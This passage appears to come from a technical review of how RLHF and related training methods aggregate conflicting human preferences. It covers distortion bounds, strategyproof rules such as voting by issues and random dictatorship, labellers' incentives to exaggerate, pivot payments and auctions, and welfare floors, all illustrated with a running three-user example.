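A developer can estimate V without names, using only pairs of labels known to come from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to make an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that doesn't use a reward model.

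If every type of user labelled every comparison, training could use only the comparisons on which all the types agree. This method is exact but wasteful. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the odds that A, B and C all pick the frank answer rather than all picking the cautious one are e^(5−2−2), or about 2.7 to 1, so their summed preferences determine the odds. But they agree in only 2% of cases, and the rest are discarded. With more than three types, any method that trains the assistant directly and reliably finds the best model must discard disagreements like this. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them avoids the waste but requires training and storing more models.

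The researchers tested the agreement method on an open model with eight billion parameters, using simulated users who preferred long, short or medium texts. The reward model agreed with the true average preference in 93.9% of test cases, up from 89.6%, and a model trained directly agreed in 71.7%, up from 67.4%. The gains are modest, and the researchers obtained the data by sampling simulated labels until all three types of user agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

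### How much average welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss can get. They measure distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that a method delivers. They consider one prompt with a finite list of responses, utilities between 0 and 1, and an unlimited number of users who choose by the Bradley–Terry rule with precision β. If each user makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

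(β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. To see roughly where the bound comes from, suppose one user in a hundred values one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the other ninety-nine each value that response at 0 and all others at 0.0043. Choosing that response over a rival would gain the one user 1 and lose the other ninety-nine about 0.43 in total. Yet the response gets only half the picks against any rival, because the logistic curve flattens for large differences in value, so her strong preference counts for less than its full size.

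Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model that no alternative would beat in pairwise votes, meets this bound exactly. RLHF and DPO do worse. When choices are precise, their distortion can be twice as high, and the best guarantee Gölz and colleagues prove for them is the square of the bound, or about 5.5 here. Changing the training method can limit the damage, but some of it comes from the data. These ratios don't apply to the three users, whose welfare is measured against a coin flip and can be negative, and they don't show who bears the loss.

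### Ignoring what everybody wants

The results above show that pooled labels do not reliably identify what is best on average, whether rewards are linear or unrestricted. Linearity matters when everyone prefers one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues' analysis implies that the preferred response always gets the higher score if rewards are unrestricted. Ge and colleagues show that it may not in linear social choice, where voters and the reward model all score a fixed set of responses by weighted sums of features.

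*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem that covers the Bradley–Terry reward model and a broad class of other convex training losses. The proof constructs two responses with almost identical features. Everyone prefers the same one, but the parameters that best fit the rest of the data rank the other one higher. The same construction shows that the reward model can fail to match the majority's ranking even when some linear reward would reproduce it.

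Ge and colleagues obtained better guarantees by adapting an existing voting rule, according to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). Nasipuri and colleagues have since proposed an algorithm that learns a linear reward and breaks these two requirements less often than the Bradley–Terry model does.

Pooled RLHF can also leave every user worse off than necessary. In the example with three problems, it has an impact of (−1/9, 1/9). A developer could instead have the model always choose caution in the first problem and plain wording in the second, and give the frank and plain answer two thirds of the time in the third. The impact would be (−1/9, 2/9), which any finite model can approach but not quite reach. A, B and C would each gain 1/9, with no need for compensation between them. The labellers settle each problem separately, so B and C cannot offer A more of the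 frank and plain answer in return for more caution where wording is not at stake.

### Groups in the Community Alignment data

Wojtowicz and colleagues also compared pooled RLHF with the utilitarian rule for the annotators in Community Alignment, averaging the participation externalities within demographic groups. They draw no conclusion about which groups help or harm others, so the comparison does not establish that pooled training burdens any particular group. They report that when choices are very precise, some annotators fare worse than they would with a coin flip, under both pooled RLHF and the utilitarian rule.

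### What changes in a real pipeline

The lottery describes a model that follows the fitted choice rates. In practice, developers usually train the assistant to seek high rewards, with a penalty for straying from the model they started with. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Shirali and colleagues give the standard formula for the resulting model. With two possible answers and a penalty of strength κ, it reduces to

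odds of the frank answer = starting odds × (odds among labels)^(1/κ)

Error-free labels from A, B and C split 1 to 2. If the starting model is evenly balanced and κ is 1, the trained model has the same 1-to-2 odds as the lottery. If κ is 0.1, the odds become 1 to 1,024, which is practically majority rule. With plain wording, A's welfare falls to about −1, and B and C get about 0.75 each.

The starting model can also outweigh the labels. If it was frank 90% of the time and κ is 1, the trained model is frank 82% of the time, even though two thirds of the labels favour caution. A gets 1.05, while B and C get −0.07 each. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate how a penalty on the squared size of the parameters would shift the impact, but they have no equivalent result for the KL penalty.

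The identity also holds only if the mix of problems is the same in training and in use. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which a mismatch is disastrous. Most people like response c best and get a little value from a and none from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, so the reward model fits the choice between a and b badly and scores b higher. The starting model hardly ever produces c, and a limit on KL divergence keeps c rare, so RLHF settles on b. The distortion in such cases grows exponentially with β. It is unknown whether the distortion could be as bad if the compared responses came from the starting model.

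Milder mismatches can also change the outcome. Shirali and colleagues estimated preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys of Americans and calculated whether a different mix of comparisons could change the Borda ranking of the answer options. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from one option to another was enough to change the ranking. A developer may struggle to keep the mix constant, because the answers available for comparison change as the model changes.

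Labellers who follow written instructions apply the rule they were given rather than their own taste. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a dataset in which some labellers were told to prefer helpful and honest answers and others to prefer answers that did not comply with harmful requests. The instruction each labeller received is then another hidden context. The lottery still draws a label at random, but whoever wrote the instruction has partly determined that label.

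A rule can also affect problems it doesn't cover, because all the answers depend on the same parameters. Suppose the developer in the three-problem example requires labellers to always reject the frank and plain answer in the mixed problem, but leaves them free to choose in the other two. With error-free labels, the trained model's rate of frank answers in the frankness problem falls from 17% to 9%. Its rate of plain wording in the wording problem also falls, from 83% to 76%, although A, B and C all prefer plain wording.

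## Can a training procedure remove the gain from misreporting?

A training procedure can remove the gain from misreporting, but doing so has drawbacks. A developer can disregard how strongly people say they feel, but then a majority with mild preferences can override a minority that cares a great deal. The developer can instead charge people for their influence over the model, but then wealth affects the outcome, and the people who lose out usually receive nothing.

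The utilitarian rule gives people a reason to lie because it averages their preference vectors, and a longer vector moves the average further. When A reports (5, 1) and B and C both report (−2, 1), the average is (⅓, 1), the model is frank and plain, and B's welfare is −0.25. If B lies and reports (−4, 1), the average becomes (−⅓, 1) and the model turns cautious. B's welfare rises by 1.0 to 0.75. C gains the same amount without lying, A loses 2.5, and mean welfare falls from ⅓ to ⅙.

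B can tell this lie by clicking more consistently, picking the cautious answer 98% of the time instead of 88%. The developer can't distinguish her from someone who really feels that strongly. A can retaliate by exaggerating her preference for frank answers, and B can then exaggerate further, until the reports reveal little about how much anyone cares.

In the first version of their paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote that misreporting was not yet a major issue for chatbots. They expected it to matter more as AI systems make consequential decisions that people openly contest, which would include decisions about who gets a kidney.

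### Choosing from a menu

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever other people report. A rule that ignored everyone's reports would be strategyproof, so Wojtowicz and colleagues also look for unanimity, which means that if everyone has identical preferences, the rule must choose the model that is best for them.

Their Lemma 2, which adapts a 1990 argument by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg, describes what all strategyproof rules have in common. Each person faces a menu of possible models (more exactly, of impact vectors) that depends only on what other people report, and the rule deploys the item she likes best. Because the rule deploys a single model for everyone, that model must be each person's favorite on her own menu.

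Such a rule is strategyproof because a lie could only get a person some other item on the same menu. Conversely, every strategyproof rule works this way. The models a person could bring about by changing her report form a menu that depends only on the other reports, and her honest report must already produce her favourite model on it, or she would have a reason to lie.

The utilitarian rule fails this test. When A and C report honestly, B can bring about any of the four corners of the impact space, so all four are on her menu. She likes the cautious, plain model best, but she gets the frank, plain one if she reports honestly.

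A majority vote on each question passes the test. A and C disagree about frankness but both want plain wording, so B's vote decides only frankness. Her menu contains the two plain models, and she gets the cautious one, which she prefers. B and C outvote A on frankness and, like her, want plain wording, so A's menu contains only the cautious, plain model. A dislikes it, but no report of hers could change the result.

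The lemma can be used to check whether a given rule is strategyproof, but it does not list the rules that are. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, nobody has found an explicit description of all strategyproof rules for people who judge lotteries by expected utility, even with only finitely many options. They therefore study two families of rules that pass the test.

### Voting on one question at a time

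Majority voting is one of a family of rules called voting by issues. The developer reduces each person's report to a vote on every choice problem, +1 if she prefers the first response and −1 if she prefers the second. A function f_z then turns the votes on problem z into a number between −1 and 1, and the model picks the first response with probability ½(1 + f_z). The function must never fall when somebody switches her vote to the first response, and it must equal the shared vote when all the votes agree. By Theorem 2, every rule of this kind is strategyproof and unanimous.

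The proof rests on the formula for person n's welfare:

½E_z[f_z (α_z·θ_n)]

This is an average of terms, one for each problem, and she affects each term only through her vote on that problem. Voting honestly makes each term as large as she can make it. Exaggerating doesn't help her, because doubling a preference vector doesn't change any vote.

The function can differ between problems, provided that people's reports do not affect the developer's choice of function. For example, the developer could require a two-thirds majority for frankness about medical matters, or give doctors' votes more weight there. People do not have to vote on millions of questions, because the developer can infer their votes from a fitted preference vector. By Theorem 1, a single model can then match the resulting welfare or come arbitrarily close to it.

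### Picking one person by lottery

A random dictatorship picks one person by lottery, with fixed odds, and deploys her ideal model. Her report matters only if she is picked, and then she gets what she asked for, so she has no reason to lie. With equal odds, expected welfare is −1/6 for A and 5/12 each for B and C, the same as under pooled RLHF with error-free labels.

By Proposition 2, this has the same expected impact as voting by issues with f_z set to the average of the votes, weighted by each person's chance of being drawn. Drawing a new person for every question therefore gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one person for all questions.

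The odds must not depend on the reports. The first version of the paper said the developer also had to announce the odds in advance, but the current version points out that honesty is best under any fixed odds, so people needn't know them. The paper doesn't say how to choose the odds. A developer might like to give better odds to people who care more, but if she identified them from their reports, everyone would again have a reason to exaggerate.

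A lottery would be impractical if it required a separate model for each person, but Theorem 3 shows that one fixed model can give every user the same expected welfare as the lottery would. The match is exact if the lottery's average impact lies in the interior of the impact space. Otherwise, a model can only get arbitrarily close. In the example, all three users want plain wording, so the average impact lies on an edge of the square and no model matches it exactly. If C wanted technical wording instead, the average impact would lie inside the square, and a model could match it exactly, with parameters of about (−0.69, 0.69). That model would be frank a third of the time and plain two thirds of the time.

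Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a model's randomness as a form of compromise between conflicting individuals, but it is a compromise only on average. A patient who asks once about her headaches gets either the frank answer or the cautious one, and if she asks again she may get the other.

### Why linear preferences allow more than the lottery

Two classical theorems single out random dictatorship. Allan Gibbard's theorem of 1977 applies when people may rank the outcomes in any order. Bhaskar Dutta, Hans Peters and Arunava Sen obtained a similar result in 2002 for a convex set of outcomes, where each person has a single favourite point and strictly convex preferences. Neither theorem rules out voting by issues, because linear preferences are a narrower domain. A rule must give nobody a reason to lie, whatever preferences they might have, so more rules qualify when fewer kinds of preference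 are possible.

The four corners of the square show how much narrower the domain is. There are 24 ways to rank four models, but linear preferences allow only eight of them. They cannot represent a user who likes the frank, plain model best and the frank, technical one least. If each question were decided by majority vote, she would want to vote for frankness if plain wording was going to win and for caution otherwise. Her best vote on one question depends on the result of the other, so no fixed way of voting is always best for her. A user with linear preferences never has this problem, because frankness is worth the same to her whichever wording wins.

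Adding features would not bring this user into the theory if frankness and wording come up in different chats, because the theory averages welfare calculated separately for each choice problem. It leaves out anyone who mainly wants the assistant to behave consistently across chats. Such people can have a reason to lie under voting by issues, but not when one user is drawn at random as dictator to decide every issue.

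The theory also allows only two responses to each question. If there were three, and people could rank them in any order, Gibbard's theorem would apply within a single question. Real assistants choose among a vast number of responses, so the classical theorems may constrain them more than the results for linear preferences suggest.

### What the lottery costs

Random dictatorship disregards strength of feeling, and there is no limit to how much welfare this can waste. Suppose A's weight on frankness is 13 instead of 5. The frank, plain model would then give the group a mean welfare of 1, while a lottery with equal odds would give it 0, no better than a coin flip. Majority voting reaches zero sooner, when A's weight is 7. Proposition 3 generalises the result for the lottery. Whatever odds the developer fixes, there are preferences for which the lottery delivers as small a fraction of the best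 possible welfare as one cares to name. (The proposition requires that the impact space has at least two dimensions and that the developer cares about more than one person's welfare.)

Actual preferences may be less extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated how much a lottery with equal odds would lose in their four datasets and compared that loss with the average majority margin, the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question.

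| Dataset | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Equivalent split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 83–17 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 80–20 |
| 412 Food Rescue | 31.0% | 0.52 | 76–24 |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | about 70–30 |

The loss rises as majorities narrow. This is because the lottery's welfare, as a share of the optimum, is exactly the average margin of votes for the response with the higher average utility, weighting each question by how much the average user cares about it. For kidneys, the lottery achieves 84.3% of the optimum, although the unweighted average margin is only 0.66. People must therefore agree more on the questions the average user cares about more.

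The figure for Moral Machine may be too high. Its fitted preference vectors are very noisy, and random errors in people's inferred votes make a population look more divided than it is. The table also leaves out a benefit of the lottery, which is that it distributes welfare more equally than either the utilitarian rule or pooled RLHF when choices are very precise. Even then, some Community Alignment annotators do worse than they would with a coin flip.

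These losses come from the lottery, and another strategyproof rule might lose less. The lottery loses some welfare whenever people disagree, because it sometimes follows the minority, whereas a majority vote loses welfare only when the majority prefers the response with the lower average utility. This happens in the three-user example, where majority voting gives a mean utility of ⅙ and the lottery gives 2/9. Where large majorities mostly want what is best on average, as seems likely for the kidney decisions, majority voting should lose much less than 15.7%, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not report the losses from majority voting.

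### Exaggeration in pooled RLHF

Pooled RLHF has the same effect on welfare as following a randomly drawn labeller, which is strategyproof. By Corollary 1, pooled RLHF is also strategyproof if people label without errors and the mix of problems is the same in training and use. Each label then shows only which response a person prefers, and the procedure becomes a form of voting by issues. If each person also supplies the same share of the labels on every problem, it becomes a random dictatorship.

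People make fewer labelling errors when they feel strongly, so anyone can exaggerate their preferences by making fewer errors. Corollary 3 shows that if labels follow the Bradley–Terry rule, a person always gains by labelling as though her preferences were stronger than they are, and she gains more the more she exaggerates.

In the example, training on honest labels makes the model frank 41% of the time and plain 73% of the time. If B instead always picks the answer she prefers, the rates become 37% and 82%. Her welfare rises from 0.20 to 0.29, while A's falls from −0.11 to −0.16. B's gain of 0.09 is far smaller than the 1.0 she could get by lying under the utilitarian rule. It would shrink further with more labellers, since each supplies a smaller share of the labels. It is also smaller if people's honest choices are already almost consistent, because they have little room to exaggerate.

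If all three users exaggerate as much as they can, their labels become error-free and the model approaches the lottery. Mean welfare then rises from 0.10 to 0.22 because the model becomes plainer, which all three want. Exaggeration does damage only on frankness, where the labels lose the little information they carried about A's stronger feelings. Users therefore do have an incentive to exaggerate in pooled RLHF, but their exaggeration isn't necessarily harmful.

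### Taking the median

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied methods that track who gave each label. They showed that labellers can manipulate two existing methods, one that maximises average welfare and one that maximises the welfare of the worst-off labeller. With the first, a single liar can reduce average welfare to almost nothing even when nearly the highest possible level is achievable. In their example, the liar disagrees with everyone else and claims to care strongly about a feature that matters to no one.

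They also proved that, with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof treats responses as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose the fixed voter's favourite response is worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, while another response is worth almost 1 to everybody. Following her achieves about 1/k of the optimum. Choosing between two fixed responses can do just as badly, since both may be nearly worthless to everyone.

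To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method estimates each labeller's preference vector and its margin of error, then takes the median of the vectors feature by feature. It chooses the model that does best under the least favourable median consistent with the margins of error. In the three-user example the median is (−2, 1), so the model is cautious and plain, the same result as a majority vote. The median stays the same if B reports −4 or −400 instead of −2.

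The restriction is that the average features a model can deliver must form a box. They do in the example with two choice problems, where the impact space is a square. Adding the third problem, in which one answer is both frank and plain and the other is neither, turns the square into a hexagon, and users can then manipulate the median. Suppose three users have the vectors (−5, 0.5), (5, 0.5) and (−1, 3). The median is (−1, 0.5), so the model is cautious in the first problem, plain in the second, and gives the answer that is neither frank nor plain in the third. The third user prefers the other answer in that problem. If she reports (−0.4, 3), the median becomes (−0.4, 0.5) and the model gives the answer she prefers in all three problems.

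When the box assumption holds, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The bound also depends on how well her comparisons cover all the models the method might produce, not just the best one, because a lie could lead to any of them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the method approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. The number of comparisons has to grow much faster, because one of the error terms is proportional to the number of labellers divided by the square root of the number of comparisons each labeller makes. With ten times as many labellers, each would have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep this term constant.

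The proof also relies on the median getting close to the mean as more labellers join, which may not happen if a minority feels strongly. With a million users in the same proportions as A, B and C, using the median would still lead to caution, and using the mean would still lead to frankness. The method is therefore most useful where opinions are spread fairly evenly around the average, but in those cases the utilitarian rule and a majority vote would usually agree.

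### Charging for influence

Money allows a rule to take strength of feeling into account without rewarding exaggeration. The developer keeps the utilitarian rule but charges each person a pivot payment, equal to the loss that her report imposes on everyone else. With equal weights, person n pays

p_n = max_ψ Σ_{m≠n} θ_m·ψ − Σ_{m≠n} θ_m·ψ*

where ψ* is the impact that the rule chooses from all the reports. The first term is the most total welfare that the others could have if the rule ignored her, and the second is what they get when it doesn't. The developer calculates both from the others' reports.

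After paying, her welfare is

θ_n·ψ* + Σ_{m≠n} θ_m·ψ* − max_ψ Σ_{m≠n} θ_m·ψ

She can't affect the last term. The first two terms add up to everybody's total welfare, which the rule maximises if she reports honestly. A lie can only make the rule maximise something else, so it can never leave her better off.

In Lemma 2's terms, the payment turns each person's menu into a price list set by other people's reports. The table shows the lists for A and B when the other two users report honestly.

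| Model | Price to A | A's welfare after paying | Price to B | B's welfare after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, plain | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Cautious, plain | 0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Frank, technical | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −1.75 |
| Cautious, technical | 1.0 | −2.5 | 2.5 | −2.25 |

A does best by paying 2.0 for the frank, plain model, which is worth 2.5 more to her than the cautious, plain one. Her payment is three times the ⅔ given earlier because that figure was an average over the three users. B does best by reporting honestly and paying nothing. If B lied to make the model cautious, she would pay 1.5 for a gain of 1.0.

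Wojtowicz and colleagues note that their participation externality is the counterpart of this payment, but they do not propose charging anyone. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) do propose charging in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*. They imagine a company that trains one model for several groups, such as the departments of a firm or the hospitals of a city, and divides the cost among them. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for differing from the starting model.

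Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that a group can gain by reporting a lower score for its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report. This holds if the group prefers some responses to others and its true score for its least favourite is above zero. When that score is already zero, they show that some other lie is very likely to work. Groups may also overstate their size.

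For example, suppose two equally large hospitals disagree about which of two answers is better. Each scores its favourite at 1 and the other answer at 0.4. With an evenly balanced starting model and a KL penalty of strength 1, the trained model gives each answer half the time if both hospitals report honestly, and each hospital gets an average score of 0.70. If one hospital reports 0 instead of 0.4, the model gives its favourite answer 60% of the time. That hospital's true average score rises to 0.76, and the other's falls to 0.64.

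Sun and colleagues extend the pivot payment to this setting by counting the penalty along with the other groups' losses. In the example, the lying hospital's payment rises from 0.04 to 0.12, which is more than it gains. They also show that, under certain conditions, this is essentially the only payment that makes honest reporting the best strategy. Small errors in the reported preferences create only a small incentive to lie, which matters because a developer can only estimate people's preferences. Experiments with real language models found profitable lies and evidence that the payments discourage them.

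*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and Kong, 2024) applies the same branch of economics to individual labellers. The labellers give a probability for each response instead of picking one, which leaves them much room to exaggerate. The paper's mechanism makes truthful reports optimal, and the resulting rule for combining them maximises a measure of social welfare.

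### Auctions over a model's words

Advertisers already pay for influence, so researchers have designed auctions for the text a model writes. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023), Dütting and colleagues let each advertiser bring its own language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), the auction combines the models' probabilities into one set, giving more influence to advertisers who bid more. The payment rule resembles that of a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The design assumes very little about what advertisers want, but Sun and colleagues point out that it deals with bids and doesn't address advertisers who misreport their preferences.

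*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (2023) objects that expressing a preference about every token would require a lot of communication from advertisers, and suggests that they bid on the finished output instead. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) presents another auction, MOSAIC, in which advertisers pay to shift a model's output towards their preferences. MOSAIC could combine the preferences of any self-interested parties, but only where charging them money is reasonable. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) applies the idea to generated images.

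Pivot payments suit advertising better than most other uses of a shared model, because advertisers have budgets and can estimate what a sale is worth. But the payments cover only the harm that bidders do to one another. A reader who gets worse advice because of an advertiser's influence is not a bidder, so her loss doesn't raise the advertiser's payment unless the auctioneer also gives weight to her preferences.

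### Who pays, and who gets the money

Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical". Collecting them is one difficulty, but there are deeper ones.

Charging money requires an exchange rate between money and welfare. Sun and colleagues scale every group's reward model in the same way, then assume that a group's utility is its reward minus its payment. The choice of scale can determine who pays. If the best possible outcome counts as 1 for each of the three users, the model becomes cautious, A pays nothing, and B and C pay about 0.33 each.

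Letting people state their preferences in dollars would put them on a common scale but give the rich more influence. Suppose a frank model gives A 0.5 more units of welfare than a cautious one, and she would pay $10 per unit. B and C would each lose 1.0 unit from a frank model but can afford only $1 per unit. Frankness is then worth $5 to A, while caution is worth $2 to B and C together, so training produces a frank model. Total welfare is 1.5 units lower than with a cautious model, even though everyone reported truthfully. This is less troubling for departments of one firm, which share a budget, than for patients who use a medical assistant.

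Pivot payments also fail when people collude. If B and C both report (−6, 1), the model becomes cautious. Neither is decisive, because the model would still be cautious if either one's report were removed, so neither pays anything and each gains 1.0. A loses the frank model but no longer pays 2.0 for it, which leaves her 0.5 worse off. One person with two accounts could do the same. Extra accounts would also distort a vote or a lottery that counted accounts instead of people, but joint exaggeration would achieve nothing there.

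The payments make people take the harm they cause into account, but they do not compensate anyone for it. A pays 2.0, which equals B and C's combined loss, but B and C are still left with −0.25 each. A has −0.5 after paying, so all three users are worse off than they would be with a free model that flipped coins. Counting only the users, the lottery and the majority vote would both be better.

Passing A's money on to B and C would compensate them fully but give them a new reason to lie. If B reported (−2.9, 1), the model would still be frank, but A's charge would rise to 2.45. If the developer then paid B the loss she claimed, she would collect 1.45 for a loss of 1.0.

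A rebate preserves strategyproofness if it depends only on other people's reports. For instance, the developer could give each user a third of what the rule would have collected without that user. Without B, A would have paid 1.0 for the harm to C, so B gets ⅓. C gets ⅓ by the same calculation. Both end up slightly better off than with a coin flip, at about 0.08 each. The remaining 1.33 has to go somewhere else. If the developer keeps it, she profits from her users' disagreements, since users who all want the same model pay nothing.

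## Can limits on harm be written into the training objective?

Limits on harm can be written into the training objective if the developer knows each person's preference vector. A pivot payment makes A pay for outvoting B and C but does not reduce their loss. A welfare floor limits that loss by setting a minimum that the training rule must maintain for a given person's or group's welfare. In the example with three users, the developer can ensure that nobody does worse than with a coin flip by giving up an eighth of the group's welfare. With many users, however, one person with unusual tastes can cause the floors to greatly reduce everyone else's welfare, whether or not she reports those tastes honestly.

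### Cutting the impact space

B's welfare is θ_B·ψ, so guaranteeing her at least b is a linear inequality in the impact vector ψ. It rules out the impacts that give B less than b, which all lie on one side of a plane (a line, when there are two features). The remaining impacts still form a convex set. Wojtowicz and colleagues write each such guarantee as g_n·ψ ≥ c_n, where g_n is a list of weights and c_n is a threshold, and maximise the group's welfare over the impacts that satisfy every guarantee.

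Their Theorem 4 says that if any impact satisfies all the guarantees, there is a best one, ψ*, and there are multipliers ρ_n ≥ 0 such that ψ* also maximises

(θ̄ + Σ_n ρ_n g_n)·ψ

over the whole impact space, with no guarantees imposed. The multiplier is zero for any guarantee that ψ* satisfies with room to spare, so only the binding guarantees affect the objective. Because the impact space is a polytope, the developer is solving a linear programme, and the duality theorem for linear programmes supplies the multipliers.

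When the limit is a floor on person n's welfare, g_n is her preference vector. The new objective is then a weighted sum of everyone's welfare in which person n's weight is w_n + ρ_n instead of w_n (Corollary 2).

In the example, with preference vectors of (5, 1) for A and (−2, 1) for B and C, the best model without floors gives B and C a welfare of −0.25 each. If the developer instead guarantees everyone at least zero, the welfare they would get from a coin flip, the floor for B and C requires −2ψ₁ + ψ₂ ≥ 0. All three users want plain wording, so ψ₂ stays at its maximum of ¼, and ψ₁ can be at most ⅛. The best impact is therefore (⅛, ¼), which means the model follows A's preference on frankness 75% of the time and always uses plain wording. A gets ⅞, B and C get 0, and mean welfare falls by 12.5%, from 1/3 to 7/24.

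### The price of a guarantee

The multiplier ρ_n is also the rate at which the best achievable welfare falls as the developer raises the threshold c_n, wherever that welfare changes smoothly with c_n. To raise the floor for B and C together by 0.1, the developer must lower ψ₁ by 0.05. B and C each gain 0.1 and A loses 0.25, so mean welfare falls by about 0.017, or ⅙ per unit increase in the floor. The best achievable welfare is also concave in the thresholds (Theorem 4), so each further increase of the same size in a floor lowers welfare by at least as much as the last.

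The loss to the group comes from B's and C's floors jointly. If the developer lowered only B's floor, C's would still keep the model from changing, and the group would gain nothing. Any two multipliers for B and C that add up to ⅙ satisfy the theorem. For example, multipliers of 1/12 each raise B's and C's weights from 1/3 to 5/12.

Wojtowicz and colleagues say that a developer can implement the constrained solution as ordinary weighted-welfare maximisation, but the new weights do not single out the solution's 75% rate of frank answers. With these weights, the summed preference vector is (0, 7/6), so the reweighted group is indifferent about frankness and every rate of frank answers is equally good under the new objective. If the developer scaled up this vector, as one would to reach an ordinary utilitarian optimum, the model would be frank only half the time and mean welfare would fall by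 25% instead of 12.5%. To get 75%, the developer has to calculate the target impact first and then solve for the parameters that produce it. Here the parameter for frankness is log 3, or about 1.1, and the parameter for plain wording is as large as practicable.

### Which guarantee?

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest three levels for an individual floor. The developer can promise that everyone will do at least as well as under a coin flip, that they will do at least as well as under a random dictatorship, or that they will lose no more than some fraction of their best possible outcome. The same formula covers groups if the group's summed preference vector replaces the individual's. But a group floor can hide losses within the group. A and B together do well under the frank, plain model, so a floor on their joint welfare would not protect B.

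Raising a common floor as high as possible gives the max-min rule, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off person. In the example, its impact is (0, ¼). Everyone gets ¼, and mean welfare falls by 25%.

A gentler guarantee asks people to accept a personal loss when it brings enough social gain. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, had used the idea of public spirit to study voting, and Wojtowicz and colleagues turn it into a constraint. If s is the degree of public spirit, between 0 and 1, then a model is acceptable to person n when

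(1 − s) × (her loss) ≤ s × (the gain in the group's welfare)

Both quantities are measured against a reference model, such as the coin flip. When s is zero, the rule allows nobody to lose anything. In the example, the model can be frank 83% of the time when s is 0.2, and once s reaches 3/7 the constraint no longer prevents the utilitarian optimum. The name is slightly misleading, because the developer chooses one s for everybody, including B, who may have no public spirit at all.

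The table compares these guarantees. Every model in it always uses plain wording.

| Guarantee | Frank answers | Welfare of A | Welfare of B and C (each) | Loss of mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Public spirit, s = 0.2 | 83% | 1.07 | −0.08 | 8.7% |
| Lose at most 5% of own best | 79% | 0.97 | −0.04 | 10.6% |
| At least a coin flip | 75% | 0.88 | 0 | 12.5% |
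| Max-min | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| At least the equal-odds lottery | 33% | −0.17 | 0.42 | 33.3% |

In the last row, the floor leaves no room for improvement, because anything that helps A beyond the lottery hurts B and C. This changes when the assistant also faces the third, mixed choice problem. The lottery then gives A −4/9 and B and C 1/3 each. With those amounts as floors, the best model is cautious in the first problem, plain in the second, and gives the frank and plain answer in the third. B and C still get 1/3 each, and A now gets 1/3 as well. With floors, the developer can make trades across problems, which the lottery rules out.

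### Limiting the harm linked to one participant

A floor protects whoever suffers a loss. Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a rule aimed at whoever causes one. For each person n, it takes the average preference vector of everybody else, θ̄₋ₙ, and requires

θ̄₋ₙ·ψ ≥ θ̄₋ₙ·ψ₀ − b_n

Here ψ₀ is the impact of a fixed reference model and b_n is a tolerance. When the constraint for A binds, everyone but A gains weight, so her influence shrinks relative to theirs. With the coin flip as the reference and no tolerance, the rule gives an impact of (⅛, ¼) in the example, the same as with zero floors.

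They interpret a tolerance of zero as meaning that including a person cannot reduce the others' total welfare. That would be true only if ψ₀ were the impact of the model trained without her. In the example, B and C would have the cautious, plain model without A, and would get 0.75 each. With A they get zero, so her participation reduces each one's welfare by 0.75 even though her tolerance is zero. The rule keeps the others' welfare above a fixed level but does not bound the participation externality Γ.

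An obvious fix is to give each user her own reference, the utilitarian model trained without her. With zero tolerance, A's constraint then requires the cautious, plain model, which is best for B and C, while B's constraint requires the frank, plain model, which is best for A and C on average. No model satisfies both. The constraints become compatible only when the tolerance reaches 3/7, or about 0.43, measured in the average welfare of the other two users. When people disagree, some participation externality is unavoidable, and a rule can only set how much is allowed.

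### Protected people in the Community Alignment data

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the floors on the Community Alignment annotators, assuming that people choose very precisely. Under the utilitarian rule, pooled RLHF and the equal-odds lottery, some annotators do worse than with a coin flip. Floors limited their losses, but mean welfare fell further as the floor rose towards zero. Most of this fall came from a few annotators whose floors were binding. The pattern was similar when each annotator could lose at most 5% of her own best possible welfare.

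Nobody could fall below the floor in this test, because the same fitted preference vectors set the floors and measured the results. The floors bind for the people whose fitted vectors oppose the group's choices most strongly, so noise probably exaggerates some of their views. The developer may be giving up gains elsewhere because of an estimation error, while a person who really does badly gets no help. A better test would set the floors using half of each person's choices and check them on the other half.

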